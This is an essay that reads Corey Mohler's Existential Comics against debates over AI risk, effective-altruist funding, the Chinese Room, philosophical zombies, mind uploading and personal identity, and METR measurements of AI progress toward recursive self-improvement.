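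Gebru and Torres's complaint about accountability is closest to Mohler's. A company that talks about saving humanity from a future machine can call itself a safety organisation while its present products harm people. In the abstract on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they accuse the movement to build AGI of centralising power and using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and want engineers to build well-defined tools instead.

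The history of eugenics is the weaker part of the case, since an idea with disreputable origins may still be right. Evidence that people in the movement hold racist views now is more serious, because those views could affect what they do with money and power, but someone can worry about AI without sharing those views.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that they share some unusual assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should vote. But many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

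Brennan also argues that the dispute over priorities is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about people a million years from now. This seems right, and it weakens the idea that concern about AI catastrophe must be concern for the far future. But the philosophy still matters, because how much present good a person should give up for a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk depends heavily on whether trillions of unborn people count.

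Brennan is mainly answering Torres's other writings, including a call to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan's reply to that call is a good one, that billions of people depend on technology to stay alive. But it barely addresses the accusation that companies use talk of safety to avoid blame, which they could do even if every longtermist were sincere.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

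The accusation of distraction became common after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The accusation is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI catastrophe. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be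 the same across groups. Everyone then rated various effects of AI.

The catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they had tested. If people had a limited capacity for worry, these ratings should have fallen. People also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

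In the second experiment, one result went the other way. The readers of catastrophe headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just over the customary threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a difference of +0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. The drop was probably due to chance, though a critic could reasonably ask for another experiment.

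The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the study by treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, while Gebru and Torres criticize companies and funders. A survey of the public cannot detect whether a lobbyist steers a hearing toward rogue superintelligence and away from working conditions, or whether a foundation turns down one grant to pay for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

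If anything, warnings about extinction seem to hold the public's attention poorly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

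Coefficient Giving's spending on the poor has grown too. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. The previous commitment for that year was $175 million, which GiveWell had welcomed as an increase. Coefficient Giving also announced a $276 million grant, co-funded with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a $165 million fund to help countries cope with cuts in foreign aid. The AI funding has not driven out the malaria funding, though these sums don't show which cause got more in 2026, because some may overlap or cover more than one year.

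Moore (2026) roughly estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that half of all effective giving in 2025 went to global health and 30% to reducing catastrophic risks, up from 20% the year before. Coefficient Giving accounts for much of the emphasis on catastrophic risks. It gave about half of its money to catastrophic risks and 35% to global health, while everyone else together gave about 10% to catastrophic risks and 70% to global health.

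Even so, a billion dollars spent on AI safety could have bought bed nets instead. At $4,000 per life, it could have saved 250,000 people, if the cost held at that scale. The AI estimate is also out of date. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill noted that the main foundation in the field was spending under $30 million a year, and they called neglectedness crucial to their argument. The same foundation now spends more than thirty times as much, and the next billion will probably achieve less than the first.

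Effective altruists have not forgotten the poor, as their spending on bed nets shows, but on Moore's figures they mostly leave alone the system that Mohler blames for poverty. Moore's categories are global health, catastrophic risks, animal welfare and climate change, with about 5% left over, and none of the four is about wages, unions or who owns companies.

### Sanders, Casar and the 2026 midterms

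In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that the ban would cover existing systems, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

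Sanders has complained about billionaires and low wages for decades, so it would be hard to argue that stories about superintelligence have made him forget these issues, or that he took up those stories because they suit the owners of AI companies.

The November midterm elections also count against the idea that one worry displaces another. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills they blamed on data centres. The newsletter Transformer reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well in the same elections, while the AI industry's groups did poorly. It would be odd for the industry's groups to compete with the safety groups if warnings of catastrophe simply served the industry.

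Transformer also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Nobody knows what candidates would have talked about if they had never heard of superintelligence. The new Congress's choice of which bills to spend time on will be a harder test.

The note to comic 123 defines socialism as workers owning the means of production, and none of this would meet that definition. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor lower electricity bills would change who owns the AI companies. Mohler's Zizek has some sympathy for politicians like Sanders and wouldn't oppose a higher minimum wage, but he wants socialists to stay sharply critical of anyone who only makes capitalism more bearable.

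## Thinking machines, uploaded minds and the singularity

Sanders's bill and the longtermists' arithmetic both assume that machines might one day outthink people. Mohler is more doubtful. In the note to Existential Comics' *Philosophy vs the Terminator* (comic 626, online by early December 2025), he describes modern generative AI as "sort of John Searle's Chinese Room come to life". He writes that these systems can pass simple Turing tests but "fall apart very quickly under real scrutiny", because they lack the consciousness and understanding that Searle thought a program could not supply. He sounds less relaxed in the caption, where he says that the puzzles websites use to keep out robots also teach computers to recognise things like bridges, so people are training the Terminator to get past them.

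### The Chinese Room

Searle, an American philosopher, published his thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an enormous rule book in English. People outside push slips of Chinese writing under the door. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules call for and pushes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. It handles symbols by their form (syntax) and has no access to their meaning (semantics), so running the right program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

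Mohler has Hilary Putnam, who developed functionalism in the 1960s and later abandoned it, argue the other side. Functionalists define a state of mind by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state normally results from injury and leads to distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Neurons do that job in people, but something else could do it, just as a mousetrap can use a spring or glue. On this view, the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese.

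Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can answer that the memorised program is a second mind in the same head, unknown to the first. This sounds odd, but Searle's premise that a man could memorise such a large book is also odd.

Functionalists don't have to think chatbots have minds, either. In Mohler's version of the reply, the room understands if it is *functionally* indistinguishable from a human brain. Matching a person's conversation is a much lower standard, and a chatbot might meet it even if its internal organisation is quite different from a brain's.

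In his note to Existential Comics' *John Searle Enters the Matrix*, Mohler leans towards Searle but doesn't agree with him on everything. He says the New York Times asked Searle for an article about *The Matrix* but never printed it, because Searle wrote that the story was incoherent. Mohler thinks online multiplayer games show that a shared artificial world makes perfect sense. He adds that, as far as he knows, Searle never played World of Warcraft, "so that's probably where he went astray".

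### Real scrutiny

Searle assumes that the Chinese room answers perfectly, so his argument gives no reason to expect that a machine without understanding will fail a test. Mohler added that prediction himself, and unlike Searle's conclusion, it can turn out to be false.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used a three-party version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel, who played 1,023 games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

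Both successful models had instructions to play roughly a shy young person who knows internet slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Most judges also just made small talk. Mohler could fairly say that he had already allowed for this result, since the paper came out months before his note and a five-minute chat is clearly a simple Turing test.

In about the spring of 2023, Mohler ran an informal experiment of his own for Existential Comics' *Reverse Turing Test* (comic 497). He asked ChatGPT to test whether he could pass as a machine. It asked for his disk usage, network latency, active processes, temperature and system time. Mohler gave the time as "today" and reported "processes not found, BEEP". ChatGPT praised his concise answers and told him that he might well have passed, and he called it a stupid computer.

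That was a fair criticism of ChatGPT in 2023, but mathematics has since provided a harder test. In July 2025, before Mohler wrote about the Terminator, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This is about as strict as tests get, because one wrong step ruins a proof. The result also meets Altman's forecast that systems capable of novel insights would arrive in 2026.

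The proof fits badly with Mohler's picture of a machine that can only "make a statistical guess at what other people might have said", because nobody had said this before. Language models first learn to predict human text, but developers then train them further by rewarding correct answers, which can take them well beyond what a typical person would write. A system that does superb mathematics may still be recognisable as a machine in an hour's conversation about its childhood, but "fall apart very quickly" is now wrong as a general description of AI.

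### Zombies, human and otherwise

Searle could accept all of these results without changing his argument, because they show what machines can do and he was asking whether machines have conscious minds. Mohler draws this distinction in the note to Existential Comics' *Turing Test*, where he writes that Turing never claimed his test would show that a machine was conscious, "but some people believe that anyway". In the caption, a dog passes a version of the test by barking, barking more and not stopping when someone yells at it.

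Existential Comics' *Philosophy Humans* (comic 67, probably from early 2015) parodies the best-known argument for keeping the two questions apart. Chalmers asks us to imagine a zombie, a creature that has no conscious experience but is otherwise the same as a human being. He argues that if we can imagine it without contradiction, it is possible in principle, even if none exists. The physical facts then don't guarantee consciousness, so he concludes that physicalism (the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical) is false.

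Mohler describes the zombie as something that *behaves* exactly like a human, which makes Chalmers's argument look easier to dismiss than it is. A physicalist can accept an unconscious robot that behaves like a human, provided that it works differently inside, but the argument requires an atom-for-atom duplicate of a human.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the strip's other zombie, thinks the thought experiment is incoherent because anything that functioned as humans do would be conscious. The zombie would complain about its headaches and lie awake worrying about death, and Dennett would say that anyone who still calls it a zombie hasn't imagined it in enough detail.

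Given his zombies, Chalmers might seem likely to deny that a machine could be conscious, but he thinks a good enough copy of a brain probably would be. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines tiny devices that replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each device reproduces the inputs and outputs of its neuron exactly, so the person behaves as before and goes on claiming to be conscious. There are three possibilities for the person's experience:

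- It vanishes suddenly. Then replacing one neuron, or even part of one, makes the difference between a full conscious life and nothing.
- It fades. Then at some stage the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours look as vivid as ever.
- It stays.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. He thinks a simulation of a conscious system would itself be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He still considers zombies logically possible but doesn't expect that any exist.

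The argument assumes that a device can copy a neuron's behaviour perfectly, and Chalmers grants that it can't if some of what neurons do can't be computed. The argument also gives little reason to think that chatbots are conscious. Nobody made one by copying a brain neuron by neuron, so a chatbot could behave like a person without the organisation that Chalmers relies on. He adds that we have no "consciousness meter" to check directly whether something is conscious.

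### How much people think like chatbots

In his note to "Intelligent Life of Earth" (comic 644, probably from early 2026), Mohler reverses the comparison. He writes that most people, including himself and the reader, get their knowledge most of the time by repeating what others have said. The more often people hear something, the truer it seems to them, which is why you can guess someone's ideas quite well from where and when they lived. He thinks this is also why some people have recently spent so much to buy social media sites. They want certain things repeated more often, "to train us like they train A.I. chatbots". He names nobody, but Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, is the obvious candidate.

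Mohler's remedy is to use consciousness, the one thing he thinks people have and machines lack. By this he means asking where our ideas came from and whether we understand them. The zombie argument uses the word in a different sense. A machine might check the origin of its beliefs and drop the ones it couldn't support without feeling anything, and many people with rich inner lives never check. If anything, the note weakens his case in the Terminator strip. People who mostly operate like chatbots have still accomplished a great deal, as he admits in the caption, so machines might too.

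"Science Solves Philosophy" (comic 294, probably from about mid-2019) makes fun of people who trust an answer because of where it came from. The comic is part of Existential Comics' *Philosophy News Network* series, and in it the philosopher Mary Midgley interviews a scientist whose machine can supposedly answer any philosophical question. The machine tells her that stealing to feed a starving family is moral and that God does not exist. Then a voice inside it complains about the heat. The scientist blames "science atoms", but the machine bursts open and a man called Steve falls out. When the scientist protests that Steve is at least a scientist, so surely his speculations are grounded in science, Steve says they aren't.

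The joke is about scientists who think their opinions on philosophy are science, and it probably predates ChatGPT by about three years. Still, the box reverses Searle's Chinese Room. Searle's man gives excellent answers that he doesn't understand, while Steve understands the questions but has no special authority to answer them. A person who asks a chatbot whether stealing is wrong has some reason to worry that it doesn't understand its answer and that it has no special authority to give one.

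Midgley also asks whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every part, and the machine, Steve, says no. If Steve is right, someone who moved into a computer a few neurons at a time would not be the same person afterward.

### The teleporter and the copy

Mohler's first strip, "The Machine", is about leaving the body by teleportation. As Bates recounts in *This Comic Will Make You Wonder What “You” Even Means*, its hero decides that he is made up of countless selves, one of which dies each night when he falls asleep. He steps into the machine to begin a new life. Afterwards he scolds his past selves for living only for pleasure, takes up steady work, treats others kindly, and dies content.

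The machine resembles one that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In *We are not human beings*, Parfit (2012) imagines pressing a button that makes a device on Earth destroy his body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal sends this information to Mars, where a second device builds a perfect copy out of new material. The person who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 12*, points out that Star Trek fans can't agree on whether the Enterprise's transporter moves a traveller's own molecules or makes a copy. Parfit's machine definitely makes a copy, and so does uploading, except that the uploaded copy runs on a computer.

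The comparison with sleep can support either side. The strip's hero concludes that ordinary sleep is as deadly as the teleporter. The philosopher Joel Marks (2012), in *The Sleeper Wakes*, makes the same comparison but wonders whether the teleporter is as harmless as sleep. Someone will wake on your pillow tomorrow believing they are you, nobody will notice a difference, and Marks can't see what has been lost. Someone who thinks a person is a living animal will reject the comparison, because a sleeper's brain is still there in the morning.

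"The Machine" changed the mind of the blogger Robert Sharp, who wrote in 2015 that he had thought teleporting would kill him and leave a copy that only believed it was the original. The strip persuaded him that the patterns in a mind matter and the material doesn't. This led him to the unpleasant conclusion that dementia could kill the self before the body dies.

Sharp's new view has trouble when the scanner leaves the original alive. Suppose, as Chalmers does, that a computer runs a copy of Dave called DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, walks out of the laboratory. BioDave will naturally think he is Dave, with Dave's friends and bank account, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how shooting the original would turn DigiDave into Dave. Having the same pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person, because an exact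 twin would have it too, and killing you while sparing the twin would still kill you.

Parfit answered that identity isn't what matters. Dave could survive as both, much as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. In his note to the comic *The Bar Tab*, Mohler summarises the underlying view that no single self persists through time and only psychological connections link us to our past selves. On that view, the hero of "The Machine" is right that nothing deeper than these connections persists overnight, but he need not call this dying, since the connections are still there in the morning.

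### One percent at a time

Chalmers argues for gradual uploading as a way to avoid making a copy. In his example, 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month with circuits that do exactly the same work, and Dave*ₙ* is the result after *n* months. Dave₁ is surely Dave, since replacing 1% of a brain with a perfect substitute shouldn't kill anyone. By the same reasoning, Dave₂ is Dave₁, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left. If each is the same person as the one before, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

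This argument has the same form as a notoriously bad one. Removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, yet after enough removals there is no heap. A critic can say that Dave survives a little less each month and is gone by the end. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, so this critic may have to say that ordinary life is gradually killing us too. He also imagines Dave staying awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness, which he considers very strong evidence of survival.

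Speeding up gradual uploading brings the problem back. If it is safe over a hundred months, it seems safe over an hour, then a second, and then all at once, which is the destructive uploading that looked like death in BioDave's case. Chalmers thinks an opponent's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A duplicate ship assembled from scratch is arguably a new ship, even though rebuilding a ship plank by plank preserves it. Chalmers is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, but unsure enough about destructive uploading that he would hesitate.

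Other philosophers are more pessimistic. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the teleporter's passenger survives, and 31% the view that the passenger dies. That survey had no question about uploading, but David Bourget and Chalmers included one in their 2020 survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* reports that about 54% favoured death and 27% survival.

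Mohler's hero finds "no grand meaning in a life so short, nor in a longer one", which is a different point and would hold even if uploading worked. A transhumanist can agree and still want the longer life, because if steady work and kindness made the short one worth living, another thousand years of them would presumably be worth having.

### Is the loop closing?

Mohler seems to have mostly left the singularity alone, at least by name. *Corey Mohler Online* (De Parto, 2025) lists 17 strips with science-fiction and fantasy themes, chosen for a club meeting. Eight are about Dungeons & Dragons, and none has the singularity, transhumanism or uploading in its title. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out "The Machine". The caption of Mohler's *Terminator* strip comes closer to the subject with "All machines are mortal", a play on Simone de Beauvoir's *All Men Are Mortal*, a novel about a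 man who can't die and finds that nothing matters to him any more.

Others use the word "singularity" more loosely. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* that Musk applied it in February 2026 to a website where AI agents post messages to each other. Good and Chalmers described a more demanding version, in which AI must help build better AI and each advance must make the next one come sooner.

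The best measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

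This growth is extremely fast, but a fixed doubling time never produces a singularity. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about the autumn of 2028, and it would still be finite on every later date. A singularity requires the doublings to speed up, though not by as much as in Chalmers's example, where each took half as long as the last. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, though the physical limits would still apply.

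It has shrunk so far. In March 2025, METR estimated it at about seven months, averaged over the previous six years. But that is one rough halving, and it doesn't show that AI caused it. Companies were also spending far more on computers.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of what is driving its AI progress. In October 2026 it reported that this progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement,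 meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The October account deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was describing his own products. Both accounts could also be true. Progress may get harder as the easy improvements run out. Good's loop could then be running without an explosion, with AI doing a large share of the work but only keeping the pace steady.
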